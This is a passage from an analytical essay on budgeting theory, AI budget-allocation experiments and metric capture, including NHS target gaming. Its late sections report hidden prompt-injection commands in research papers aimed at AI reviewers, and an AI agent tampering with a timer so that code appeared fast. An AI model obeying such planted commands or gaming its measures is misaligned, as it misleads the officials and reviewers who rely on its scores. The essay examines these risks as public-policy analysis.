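Verne Lewis offered an answer in his 1952 article "Toward a Theory of Budgeting". *Alternative Budgeting* (Sprunk 1964), a master's thesis on defense budgeting, explains it in detail. Lewis treated public spending as applied economics and relied on marginal utility, the benefit from one more unit of something. This benefit usually shrinks as the quantity grows, so a town's first clinic does more good than its fifth. A government should therefore move money from programs where the last dollar does less good to programs where it would do more, until the last dollar does equal good in every program. The economist Arthur Pigou, whom Key had quoted, applied the same rule to battleships and poor relief.

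Lewis also proposed that officials submit a basic estimate along with outline plans for other amounts, perhaps in steps of 10 percent, so that their superiors could see what each step would add or remove. The decision packages of zero-based budgeting later used much the same idea. Key had suggested placing alternatives side by side, but thought that the structure of government often prevented it. Lewis disagreed about the federal budget. He thought it already forced the president and Congress to compare competing claims, but that they lacked information about how a larger or smaller sum would affect each program.

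Lewis knew that officials often lacked the numbers the rule needed. He replied that finding the right numbers was a "fundamental and difficult problem" but separate from the problem of how to calculate with them. He was right, but this only partly answers Key's question, because some of the missing numbers are not facts that an official could look up.

### The calculation and its weights

In modern notation, the problem is to choose the spending on each of n programs, x₁ to xₙ, so as to maximize

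w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + … + wₙfₙ(xₙ)

while keeping x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ within the total budget, B. Here fᵢ(xᵢ) is what program i achieves with its money, in its own units, such as hospital stays avoided or people in work. The value weight wᵢ converts those units into a common one. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying them all by ten leaves the best budget unchanged.

If every program has diminishing returns, the best budget satisfies Lewis's rule, wᵢfᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ, for each program that receives money. Here wᵢ is the weight officials give to the program's benefits, fᵢ′(xᵢ) is the extra benefit from its last dollar, and λ, which is the same for every program, is the value of one more dollar in the budget. A moderate disagreement about the weights can produce a large disagreement about how to divide the money. Suppose two equally productive programs share $100 million, and the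 benefit of each grows with the square root of its spending, so that four times the money buys twice the benefit. With equal weights, each gets $50 million. If officials decide that one program's benefits count double, the best split becomes $80 million for that program and $20 million for the other.

The earlier example of the clinic, job-training and road-repair programs shows the same thing without calculus. After funding the three minimum packages, the local government has $14 million left for restorations that cost $8 million, $6 million and $6 million. Suppose restoring the clinic would prevent 400 hospital stays, restoring job training would put 300 more people in work, and restoring road repair would prevent 60 serious injuries. The government can afford any two restorations but not all three, so it drops the one worth least. The table gives each avoided hospital stay a weight of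 1 and uses three different sets of weights for the other two outcomes.

| Weight of a job | Weight of an injury avoided | Clinic | Job training | Road repair | Restoration dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 400 | 300 | 240 | Road repair |
| 1 | 6 | 400 | 300 | 360 | Job training |
| 2 | 7 | 400 | 600 | 420 | Clinic |

The three programs and their results are the same in every row, but each program loses once. If a job counts the same as a hospital stay, the choice between road repair and job training depends on whether preventing an injury is worth more or less than five jobs.

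Anyone can do these sums by hand. Larger allocation problems need a computer, but George Dantzig devised the simplex method for solving them in 1947, eighteen years before Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt PPBS. The PPBS staffs could not compare health with education because they had no agreed weights to put into the calculation, not because they lacked computing power. A faster computer would only have calculated the results of guessed weights sooner.

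### What the PPBS analysts could compare

Some comparisons, such as whether a mobile clinic could treat the same patients for less, need no weights, while others do. Charles Hitch, the comptroller who ran the original PPBS at the Department of Defense, separated the two kinds of comparison in a book with Roland McKean that Sprunk quotes. They called a military establishment efficient if it cannot increase one capability, such as antisubmarine warfare, without reducing another. An optimal establishment must also have the right balance among capabilities, which they called a harder problem for analysis. All three budgets in the table are efficient by their definition, because moving from one to another always gains one benefit and loses a different one.

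William Gorham, who ran program analysis at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, gave the most candid statement of this limit from the civilian agencies. Aaron Wildavsky quoted his testimony to Congress in the same Joint Economic Committee volume that carried Marvin and Rouse's survey. Gorham said that the department had not tried to work out whether another million dollars would do more good in health or in education, and no longer thought such a study possible. In his view, no analysis could show whether the nation gained more from a poor child's preschool place or an old man's medical care, and these were questions of values and politics. His testimony is strong evidence because an official in that job had good reason to claim more for analysis.

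The lack of a common measure explains only part of what went wrong with PPBS. Without one, the studies gave officials little reason to move money between health and education, but some agencies also ignored studies that compared two treatments for the same illness. The Defense Department had no unit for measuring national security either, yet its system survived, partly because many of its studies compared ways of carrying out a single mission. ZBB needed no common unit because it relied on managers' rankings, but it didn't help in comparing unlike programs.

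### Four language models divide a social budget

Language models will answer the question that Gorham thought analysis could not. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok-4 divided the national social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas, split into 72 sub-categories. Each model received the same instruction to act as a public policy expert and divided each country's budget six times, for 48 runs in all. The prompt gave the total, $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany, and described each country's main social problems, but it included no value weights. For every sub-category the models had to supply a percentage, an amount and a justification of one or two sentences.

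The researchers compared the results with approximate European spending shares based on Eurostat and OECD data. The largest gap was in pensions, which take 40 to 45 percent of real social budgets. The models gave them an average of 15.3 percent for Spain and 14.1 percent for Germany. The models also gave housing more than four times its real share and employment about twice its real share. The researchers had predicted that the models would give housing too little, which suggests that a model's priorities are hard to predict.

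Part of the gap arises because the models had to spread money over education, justice, the environment and other areas that account for little or none of the reference budget. They put about 40 percent of the total into such areas, so the share left for pensions was bound to be smaller. For a fairer comparison, the last two columns of the table cover only the five areas for which the paper gives both figures, with each set rescaled to 100 percent. The reference figures are based on the middle of each range.

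| Area | Models' average (%) | Real budgets, approx. (%) | Models, five areas only (%) | Real budgets, five areas only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3 | 42.5 | 26 | 49 |
| Health | 18.6 | 27.5 | 31 | 32 |
| Employment | 11.2 | 5.5 | 19 | 6 |
| Housing | 8.7 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Children and family | 5.9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

On this basis, the shortfalls in health and family spending nearly disappear, but pensions still get only about half their real share. The extra money for housing and employment looks even larger.

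The comparison shows that the models' priorities differ from those built into current law, but not which are better. Pension spending is high because governments owe pensions to people who have paid contributions for decades, while the imaginary budget the models divided carries no such obligations. An official who thinks Spain spends too little on housing might also prefer the models' housing allocation.

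Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. The prompt may also have contributed, because it listed youth unemployment and the housing crisis among Spain's problems and housing shortages in large cities among Germany's. It also mentioned aging populations for both countries, but a model that gave extra money to whatever the prompt called a problem would still produce much of this pattern. Removing those descriptions, or changing them one at a time, could separate the two explanations.

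The models' allocations also differed from each other. For Spain, Claude gave pensions an average of 25.6 percent, DeepSeek 16.4 percent and GPT-4o 7.9 percent. The difference between the highest and the lowest is about $69 billion a year of Spain's $390 billion. The developers' nationality did not explain the differences, as the two most similar models were the American Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek. Their average allocations across the sub-categories had a correlation of 0.99 for Spain, where 1 means that the two sets rise and fall in perfect proportion. Despite this correlation, they were more than nine percentage points apart on pensions.

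The paper's significance tests probably overstate how certain the differences are. With only 24 runs per country, the test statistic cannot exceed about 22, but the paper reports values as high as 49.5. The tests seem to count each sub-category as a separate observation, although amounts from the same run depend on one another. The gap between Claude and DeepSeek on Spanish pensions is clear without a test, because Claude's six runs lay between 24 and 26 percent and DeepSeek's between 12 and 20.

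Repeated runs of one model could differ widely too. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7 to 24 percent under identical instructions. Claude's share for pensions was steady in Spain but ranged from 15 to 26 percent in Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each gave the two countries almost the same average budget, though the prompts described different problems. Claude adapted more, giving pensions a larger share than health in Spain and a smaller one in Germany.

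No model consistently gave more than 1 percent of the budget to the care of unaccompanied minors, programs against human trafficking or the integration of ethnic minorities. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán read this as a bias against politically sensitive groups, but the low percentages alone do not show that the models undervalued these groups. When 72 sub-categories share a budget, the average share is only 1.4 percent. One percent of the Spanish total is $3.9 billion, and even a small share can be generous for a program that serves few people.

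### Whether a model that allocates has supplied weights

These results suggest that dividing money among unlike programs requires value weights, which facts about the programs do not supply. If so, a model that divides the money without being given weights must have supplied its own.

Officials do not always need exact weights, because they may be able to say that one package matters more than another without saying how much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "common measure" broadly enough to include such rankings, so two values lack one only if nobody can rank them. By that standard, officials find a common measure for programs every year. But their rankings still limit the weights they can consistently hold. In the example, officials who drop road repair and think they have chosen the best budget must value an injury avoided at no more than five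 jobs and no more than about 6.7 hospital stays.

Officials can divide money without judging its benefits. If they cut every program by 6 percent, an analyst could later find weights that would justify the result, but nobody used those weights to reach it. The premise still holds for any allocation that someone defends as the best use of the money, and the makers and users of an allocation tool presumably want to defend its output that way.

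Cost-benefit analysis can narrow a dispute over how to weight different benefits, but it still requires value judgments. It converts benefits into dollars by estimating what people would pay for them. If workers accept a more dangerous job only for higher wages, for instance, the difference in pay indicates how much they value their safety. Economists might argue that such facts about preferences supply the weights, but somebody must first decide that willingness to pay is the right standard. That standard gives more influence to people with more money, since a rich neighborhood may offer more for smoother roads than a poor one can offer for a clinic. An analyst can correct for income, but the size of the correction is also a value judgment.

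The software may not contain a fixed list of weights for different benefits. If the share of the budget that DeepSeek gives to health can triple between identical runs, the model probably doesn't assign health a stable value. But each budget it produces favors some benefits over others, and an official who adopts that budget also accepts its priorities.

An analyst also can't read the weights directly from the percentages. If we treat everything except pensions as one program, and assume that the benefits of both programs grow with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling of a program's money adds the same benefit, then the best shares are proportional to the weights. Under that assumption, Claude's average budget for Spain gives pensions about four times as much relative weight as GPT-4o's does. If benefits grow with the square root of spending instead, the ratio is only about two.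 Without knowing what extra spending achieves, an analyst can see that the models differ but not how much their values differ.

The written justifications do not fill this gap. GPT-4o often cited amounts, using the word "billion" about 400 times for each country, while Claude and DeepSeek wrote more about support, care and integration. Each justification was only a sentence or two long, which left little room to explain why housing, for example, needs the money more than pensions do.

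So a modest form of the argument holds. The priorities in these budgets came from some mix of the training data, the developers' adjustments and the wording of the prompt, and no official had approved them. Under ZBB, a department head could at least ask a manager why he or she had ranked road repair last. With an allocation tool, the choice that Gorham left to politics is made in the first draft.

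A human reviewer might not remove those priorities. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Their allocations moved toward the model's bias, even when it conflicted with their original preferences. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

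### Taking the weights from voters

The obvious remedy is to take the weights from a legitimate source, such as voters. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects a city should fund. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) had language models choose the projects. Their data came from 24 real voting exercises that other researchers had run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each exercise had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000.

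The benchmark was a simple rule that divides each project's total value to the voters by its cost, then funds projects from the highest ratio down, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. This greedy rule is nearly optimal, since its selection plus one project it left out would always be worth at least as much as the best affordable budget. It can still miss the best choice. With weights of 1 for a job and 6 for an injury, the rule funds road repair first, and the clinic and job training then tie at 50 points per million dollars. If it funds job training next, the remaining $2 million won't cover the clinic, and the total is 660 points instead of 760. With 20 projects, a laptop can check all 1,048,576 combinations. Choosing projects therefore hardly requires a language model once votes have supplied the weights.

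The models that Damle and Faltings tested did worse than the greedy rule. They were two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters. Given the votes, they produced a valid answer within the budget in 80 percent of cases on average, and their choices achieved 67 percent of the benchmark's value. In one case a model picked five projects costing about $816,000 against a budget of $500,000. In its explanation it cut the list to three, but its final answer still contained all five. Qwen reached 90 percent of the benchmark with a more detailed prompt. These models date from 2024, so their arithmetic errors are poor evidence about current models, which can also run the greedy rule as a program.

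Even with complete votes, ranking projects required a value judgment about how much each approval should count. In one exercise, a project costing $8,000 had 38 approvals and another costing $27,000 had 48. If every approval counts equally, the cheaper project ranks first because it has more approvals per dollar. If an approval's weight rises in proportion to the project's cost, cost cancels out of the ratio and the project with 48 approvals ranks first. The benchmark's ranking put the 48-approval project first, but the prompt's instruction to divide approvals by cost gives the opposite order. Some of the models' shortfall may therefore come from this difference in how approvals are weighted.

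In another version, Damle and Faltings removed the votes and gave the models only the voters' age, sex and education, along with the projects and their costs. The average score was 68 percent, about the same as with the votes. They conclude that language models can infer what a community wants, but the similar scores could also mean that the models made poor use of the votes when they had them. The overlap between the projects the models expected to be popular and the top three-quarters in the real vote was 49 to 73 percent. Two random lists, each containing three-quarters of the projects, would share 75 percent of their entries on average, so these figures are weak evidence that the models can infer voters' preferences. The method is also open to an objection of principle, because it would predict the same preferences for two 70-year-old women with the same schooling, whatever either of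 them actually thinks.

Voting works best for a short list of local projects that people can picture. A national budget has thousands of items, and few voters know what most of them do. A simple count of approvals also gives little to small groups with urgent needs. Wildavsky argued that the political system already registers preferences through votes, vetoes and informal influence. According to a review reproduced on Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky* page, he thought the system could also create a spokesman for people with little influence, as the Department of Labor did for migrant laborers. A survey that feeds weights to an allocation tool would need some other way to protect such people.

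### Inferring them from past budgets

An analyst could also look for weights that make past budget decisions seem consistent, then apply them to the new total. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest a related correction, which is to train models on real budgets or put actual spending figures in the prompt. This would probably bring the pension share closer to current practice.

Correcting the model to match real budgets would also build past spending shares into its recommendations. If real budgets give housing 2 percent and an analyst treats that share as evidence of what housing is worth, the model will tend to recommend something near 2 percent again. The correction is useful to an official who wants a quick draft that respects existing commitments, but not to one who wants to know whether those commitments still make sense, because it assumes that they do.

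Past decisions also show less about weights than they seem to. Last year the local government in the example could afford all three programs at their current level. That shows at most that officials thought each restoration was worth its cost, not which they would drop first. A year in which they had to drop road repair would show more, but only that an injury counted for less than certain numbers of jobs and hospital stays. Even then, they may have dropped it for reasons unrelated to the weights, such as a lawsuit or a bargain over another bill.

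### Setting them openly

Officials could instead choose the weights themselves and publish them before anyone runs the tool. Critics could then dispute a specific weight, such as a rule that preventing one serious injury counts as much as finding work for four people. A legislature could change that weight and see which programs gained or lost. PPBS came close to this by requiring agencies to state their assumptions in program memoranda.

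Setting these ratios for a whole government becomes unmanageable. Even the 72 sub-categories in the Spanish and German experiment would need 71 ratios to weigh them against one another, and many programs produce several kinds of benefit. Wildavsky made a deeper objection in a 1961 article that Sprunk quotes, writing that a theory of what ought to be in the budget is a theory of what the government ought to do. Officials who could agree on a full set of weights would already have settled most political questions. After reviewing a century of reforms, Kelly similarly concluded that there was still no common denominator and that budgeting had followed changes in public opinion about the proper role of government.

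A smaller version is practical because officials often need only a range. An analyst can hold the estimated results fixed, vary the weights and report where the recommendation changes. In the example, if a job counts the same as a hospital stay, road repair loses its restored funding whenever preventing an injury is worth less than five jobs. Two council members who value preventing an injury at two jobs and four jobs can vote for the same budget without settling their disagreement. If their values are four and six, the disagreement leads to different votes, and a better model can't settle it for them.

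## Metric capture: when the measure is shaped by those it judges

The choice among the clinic, job training and road repair depended on predicted results as well as the weights. In a real budget, those predictions would mostly come from the managers whose budgets are at stake. Under the first set of weights, road repair lost its restored funding. If the roads manager had predicted 80 injuries prevented rather than 60, job training would have lost its funding instead. Few people outside the road program could tell which figure is right.

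Metric capture happens when people come to shape the measure used to judge them, or when the measure replaces the goal it stood for. Both can happen without anyone lying, which makes capture hard to distinguish from related problems.

### Capture, mismeasurement, Goodhart's law and fraud

A former US Labor Department measure of job training shows the differences. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the department checked whether trainees still had jobs 13 weeks after their training ended. The Congressional Budget Office's *Using Performance Measures in the Federal Budget Process* (1993) describes this as possibly the best outcome measure in the six agencies the office visited. But 13 weeks is a short time, and the figure did not show how many trainees would have found work anyway. Those faults are honest mismeasurement, because a trainee who loses the job in week 20 still counts as a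 success even if every official acts in good faith.

Capture begins when a training center reacts to the measure. It might enroll people who were likely to find work without help, or press the department to count a few hours of work a week as a job. Reporting jobs that did not exist would be fraud. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) examines a less blatant tactic in the same program. The centers had some freedom over when they recorded a trainee's departure, and they used it to improve their scores. The practice also harmed the training.

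Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure after it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control ...". *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) links the law to the British government's failure to control inflation through money supply targets. Capture can cause the collapse Goodhart described, but it can also happen earlier. If an agency helps write the measure used to judge it, that measure may never have tracked the goal.

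### Why a larger reward can buy the wrong thing

The incentive behind capture fits in a short model. A program's score is

S = e + g

where e is real improvement and g is gaming, meaning points that the manager gains without improving anything. Suppose the manager receives a reward r for each point, and that each further point of either kind is harder to get than the last. Real improvement costs the manager 2e² in effort and gaming costs ½g². The manager then does best with e = r/4 and g = r.

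With a reward of 4, the score is 5, of which 1 point is real improvement and 4 are gaming. If the government doubles the reward to 8, the score doubles to 10, of which 2 points are real. Officials who see only the score will think the increase worked very well, though four-fifths of the gain is gaming. The public may still be better off, since services did improve a little. But if a point of gaming does more than a quarter as much harm as a point of real improvement does good, every increase in the reward leaves the public worse off.

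The model treats the two kinds of effort as separate. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied the harder case where tasks compete for the same person's attention. A teacher who earns a bonus for exam results has less time for whatever the exam leaves out. When nobody can measure an important part of the job, the best bonus for the measurable part may be small or zero. Bevan and Hood conclude that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion.

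In both versions, the amount of gaming depends on how much the score matters, and under PPBS and ZBB it usually mattered little. Twelve years after the government dropped ZBB, the Congressional Budget Office found that none of the six agencies it examined used performance measures to decide how much money a program received, although evaluators had recommended these agencies as some of the best examples in government. Managers had little reason to falsify a figure that would not affect their budget. They did have reason to care about the categories others used to discuss their work.

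### Program structures that fit the agency

Agencies drew up their own program structures for PPBS, so they helped choose the categories analysts would use to compare them. Suppose a health department has one bureau for hospitals and another for clinics. A category called "care of older patients" would cover both bureaus, and an analyst might find that the clinics treat the same illness for half the cost. If the categories are instead "hospital services" and "clinic services", each bureau has a category to itself and the comparison is lost. Officials in the hospital bureau would have good reason to prefer the second list, and those in the clinic bureau might accept it to avoid a dispute.

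The wording of an objective can protect a program too. Almost anything a hospital bureau does will serve the objective of "improving hospital services". Such an objective cannot show that a program has failed, and it restates current policy as a reason for continuing it.

In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), Wildavsky called the fixation on program structure the system's most pernicious feature. Few agencies had studies covering most of their work, and without such studies, he argued, the structure was a sham that collected meaningless data under vague categories and suggested comparisons with no basis in fact.

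However, a program structure that resembles the organization chart is weak evidence of capture. Schultze's staff had good reasons for wanting categories that cut across bureaus, but an agency could honestly resist them because following the organization chart saves work and makes clear who is responsible for each line. Better evidence would be a structure that separated two activities after someone had pointed out that one could replace the other.

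Agencies' own descriptions of their measures also need checking. GAO surveyed 102 federal agencies, which accounted for 92 percent of spending in fiscal 1990, and most reported that their measures were based on results. When GAO looked at several agencies in detail, it found much less measurement than the survey had suggested, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Some respondents may have given the answer they knew looked better, while others may have defined results broadly.

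### Rankings that invite a rescue

ZBB gave managers a more direct way to influence the outcome because they ranked their own activities. A manager could rank a popular activity near the bottom, expecting someone higher up to find extra money to save it.

In the clinic example, suppose one department head runs all three programs, agrees with the values in the first row of the earlier table, and has $94 million. An honest ranking drops the road-repair restoration and keeps benefits worth 700 points, 400 from the clinic and 300 from job training. If the department head ranks the clinic's restoration last instead, the other two are worth only 540 points. But patients may protest, and the council may then add $6 million to keep all three programs at their current funding, which would be worth 940 points. Ranking the clinic last therefore has the higher expected benefit if the chance of a rescue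 is better than 40 percent. It also leaves the council with a false record that lists the most valuable restoration as the least valuable.

American officials call this the Washington Monument strategy. In the best-known case, National Park Service director George Hartzog responded to a budget cut in 1969 by closing parks and monuments two days a week. Visitors complained, and Congress restored the money. Hartzog did this without decision packages, so ZBB did not create the tactic, but it did give agencies a formal way to use it.

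There is less evidence that ZBB managers ranked packages strategically. They had the opportunity, since Sherlekar and Dean found that managers at the lower levels usually ranked packages by their own independent judgment. But an agency was unlikely to tell OMB that it had ranked its programs insincerely. Higher managers could also have corrected such a ranking. Strategic ranking probably happened, but it is a poor explanation for why the whole budget came out much as it would have without ZBB.

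A manager could also pad the minimum package. If a useful training program could run on $18 million but its manager sets the minimum at $24 million, the extra $6 million moves into the package officials are least likely to refuse. Flat percentages weakened ZBB, but they had one advantage here, since a manager cannot pad a minimum that someone else has fixed at 80 percent.

Setting a program's minimum funding level at a flat percentage of the previous year's spending rewards managers who spent heavily that year. Under ZBB, a manager who found a way to run a $30 million program for $25 million would have seen the 80 percent minimum fall from $24 million to $20 million. Economists call the general problem a ratchet effect. If this year's performance sets next year's target, managers are unwise to do too well. Bevan and Hood cite a saying that a wise Soviet factory director would fulfill the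 plan by 105 percent but never by 125.

### Targets in English hospitals

The best-documented case of capture with measurable effects comes from a system with much higher stakes. From 2001 the British government gave every hospital, ambulance service and other health organization in England a yearly rating of zero to three stars. A rating combined about 50 measures, but a few key targets, mainly for waiting times, counted most. The government published the results, and managers of poorly rated organizations risked losing their jobs. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006) reports that the fifth and last set of ratings came out in July 2005.

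Reported performance improved quickly, and investigators then found how some organizations, which the health service calls trusts, had achieved it. Bevan and Hood collected both kinds of evidence:

| Target | Reported improvement | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Some ambulance trusts managed 40% in 1999–2000; the worst managed nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of trusts had "corrected" response times to under 8 minutes |
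| Treat emergency patients within 4 hours | Share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals canceled operations during the measurement period or kept patients waiting in ambulances outside |
| No wait over 12 months for planned admission by March 2003 | Almost none in England, against 10% of patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Auditors found nine trusts that had improperly adjusted waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records |

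The ambulance figures show how little a manager has to do to appear to meet a target. The number of calls should fall gradually on either side of eight minutes. In some trusts, it spiked at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, which strongly implies that staff had recorded calls answered in eight to nine minutes as meeting the target. Trusts also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classified that way ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

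The worst documented harm occurred at a hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, though every waiting time the hospital reported could have been accurate.

Patient surveys suggest that some of the improvement was real. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69 percent in 2002–03 to 77 percent in 2004–05. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96 percent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, or start counting earlier than the hospital does, but a gap of 19 points is large.

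The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in between 7 and 33 percent of organizations. These figures count only the organizations that were caught, and Bevan and Hood say nobody knows how much of the improvement was false. Some of the evidence also predates the star ratings, so they cannot have started the practice of altering waiting lists. The auditors reported it in 2001, and three trusts had been doing it for about three years or more.

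Later research was more favorable to the targets. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper et al., 2010) compared England with Scotland and found that the targets shortened waits without evident harm to other aspects of care. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) looked for side effects of the four-hour target and found none. Averages across many hospitals can conceal serious harm at one eye clinic, but these results are evidence against the claim that a measure tied to money or jobs will inevitably do more harm than good.

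### When the applicant knows the test

AI budget tools make scores matter more, as the star ratings did. A screening tool's "cancel" label can end a contract, so vendors and grant holders have reason to care exactly what the software reads.

When a measure is first applied to existing records, the people it judges have had no chance to react to it. In 2025, officials used a short chatbot prompt to sort federal humanities grants, but the applicants had written their descriptions long before the prompt existed. Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths among doctors' patients, applied to old records, would have identified him in 1988. They argue that if Shipman had known of the check and its threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths just below it. A screening tool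 that does well in a trial on old contracts may therefore do worse on new ones, because vendors will have heard about it by then.

Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2016) gave this problem its standard form in *Strategic Classification*. The designer of a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into groups, announces it first. Each applicant then decides whether to alter the features that the classifier uses. An applicant who starts with features x and changes them to y chooses y to maximize

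f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is the value of the label that the altered application receives and c(x, y) is the cost of the alteration. The designer, knowing that applicants will do this, looks for the rule that sorts them best after they have reacted.

Suppose a tool scores grant proposals from 0 to 100 and marks those that reach 60 as "keep". The label is worth $15,000 to an applicant, and each extra point gained by rewording costs $1,000 in staff time. Applicants whose honest scores are between 45 and 60 therefore gain by rewording their proposals to reach 60. If the designer raises the cut-off to 75, only applicants whose honest scores are above 60 will find it worth reaching, so the tool again selects the right proposals. But to get the label they deserve, those with honest scores between 60 and 75 must now pay for rewording that helps nobody.

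That solution also depends on everyone facing the same costs. A university with a grants office might pay $500 a point and find it worth adding up to 30 points. A small museum might pay $1,500 a point and stop at 10. With the cut-off at 75, the university succeeds with an honest score of 46, while the museum fails with 64. Hardt and colleagues showed that a designer can compute a nearly optimal rule when the costs of changing features have a simple form and the designer knows them. For arbitrary costs the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

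Applicants sometimes respond to a tool's criteria by improving the work, although the model assumes that changing a proposal's features leaves its real merit unchanged. If a tool gives credit for an independent evaluation, a contractor may commission one and learn something from it. Designers can encourage this by rewarding features that are hard to fake and useful to have, rather than words from an approved list.

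### Writing for a machine reader

Applicants chose their words to suit the funder long before language models. NPR's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping To Stave Off Funding Cuts* (2017) found that the phrase "climate change" had become much rarer in the titles and summaries of new National Science Foundation grants that year. Researchers told NPR they were avoiding the term while continuing the work. A search for the phrase would have missed much of the climate research the foundation was funding.

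Crude screening also flags the wrong applicants, so even those with nothing to hide have a reason to reword their proposals. In early 2025 ProPublica examined a list of more than 3,400 National Science Foundation grants that a Senate committee had condemned as promoting diversity programs or left-wing ideology. The list included a study of the evolution of mint plants, whose description used the word "diversify" about the plants. The error was an honest one, but the next botanist would be sensible to choose another verb, and after enough such changes the word no longer helps identify the grants the screen was meant to find.

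A language model that processes meaning should be harder to fool with synonyms than a keyword search, but it may treat text in a document as an instruction, which a keyword search does not do. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden commands in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, all posted online before peer review. The commands, in white type or in letters too small to read, were for AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. A contractor could hide a similar command in a progress report.

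Officials can remove invisible text before the model reads a document, but persuasive visible text is harder to deal with. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye et al., 2024) tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers and found that hidden instructions raised the scores. The models were also more likely than human reviewers to repeat limitations that authors had admitted, so an author could admit a few small faults to draw attention away from a large one. A filter can't remove these admissions, because they are true and belong in the paper.

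Applicants now have language models of their own, which make rewording easier. In the earlier model, if software cuts the effort of gaming to a quarter, from ½g² to ⅛g², then with a reward of 4, gaming rises from 4 points to 16 while real improvement stays at 1. The score rises from 5 to 17, although the service is no better.

An AI agent told to raise a score may also game it in ways its user did not intend. METR, which tests AI models, gave examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 was asked to make software run faster and tampered with the timer so that the software appeared fast. A budget officer who asks such an agent to improve a government program's rating might unknowingly submit a misleading justification.

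An allocation tool can drift from its goal even if every agency is honest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large model to stand in for human judgment and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then optimized a language model to score well with one of the imitations. At first, both the imitation and the original rated its answers more highly. With further optimization, the imitation's ratings kept rising while the original's fell, because the language model had found answers that the imitation rated too highly. An allocation tool trained to maximize predicted employment could likewise learn to favor programs for which the prediction was too high.

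### More checking and more probing

The argument for AI as a remedy is that it can read what human reviewers skip. In 2002 the English auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Software could compare every trust's waiting lists with its appointment records. It could also check a contractor's claims against invoices, earlier reports and accounts from the people it was supposed to serve. A false claim would then have to agree with many documents at once, which would make gaming harder in the model rather than easier.

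This kind of check works only if the documents come from different sources. Comparing an ambulance service's own records with each other will not reveal that staff put a call in the wrong category when it came in. The survey of emergency patients was useful because the hospitals did not write it.

Officials must also want to know whether the figures are accurate. Any analyst in the 1970s could have drawn the simple chart that revealed the spike at eight minutes. Bevan and Hood point out that the government did not systematically audit the figures behind its ratings, and that a suspicious reader might conclude it preferred not to look. Ministers had promised shorter waits, and the reported figures showed them. A government that has announced large savings from an AI review would have a similar reason not to check how many were real.

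Applicants can practice on a fixed tool more easily than on a committee. A panel of human reviewers reads a proposal once, and its members change from year to year. If an agency uses a commercial model and its prompt becomes known, an applicant can buy access to the same model, score as many drafts as it likes and submit the best one, without knowing why it scored highest. Suppose one proposal's drafts differ only in wording, and their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 100 drafts will then score about 12.5 points above the average draft, enough to lift a typical proposal from 48 to just over a cut-off of 60. The best of ten would score almost 8 points above the average.

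Using one tool everywhere adds to the danger. Suppose ten agencies have separate reviewers, and a misleading phrase has an independent 10 percent chance of fooling each. On average it fools one agency, and the chance that it fools all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and prompt, the average is still one, but there is now a 10 percent chance that the phrase works everywhere. Applicants will keep looking for such phrases, and consultants will sell them. One correction to a shared tool does protect all ten agencies, if somebody notices the problem before the money is paid out.

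### Keeping the test uncertain

Bevan and Hood's remedy was to make targets less predictable. Governments would publish the procedure in advance but keep some details secret until afterwards, just as drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on. For an AI budget tool, officials could publish the criteria, draw the exact questions at random from a large set, use more than one model, and release everything once the decisions are final.

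This is easier to defend for routine monitoring than for cancellation. An organization about to lose its grant has a strong claim to know the reasons while it can still respond, and each explanation tells the next applicant something about the test. Two equal programs may also receive different labels only because they were randomly assigned different questions.

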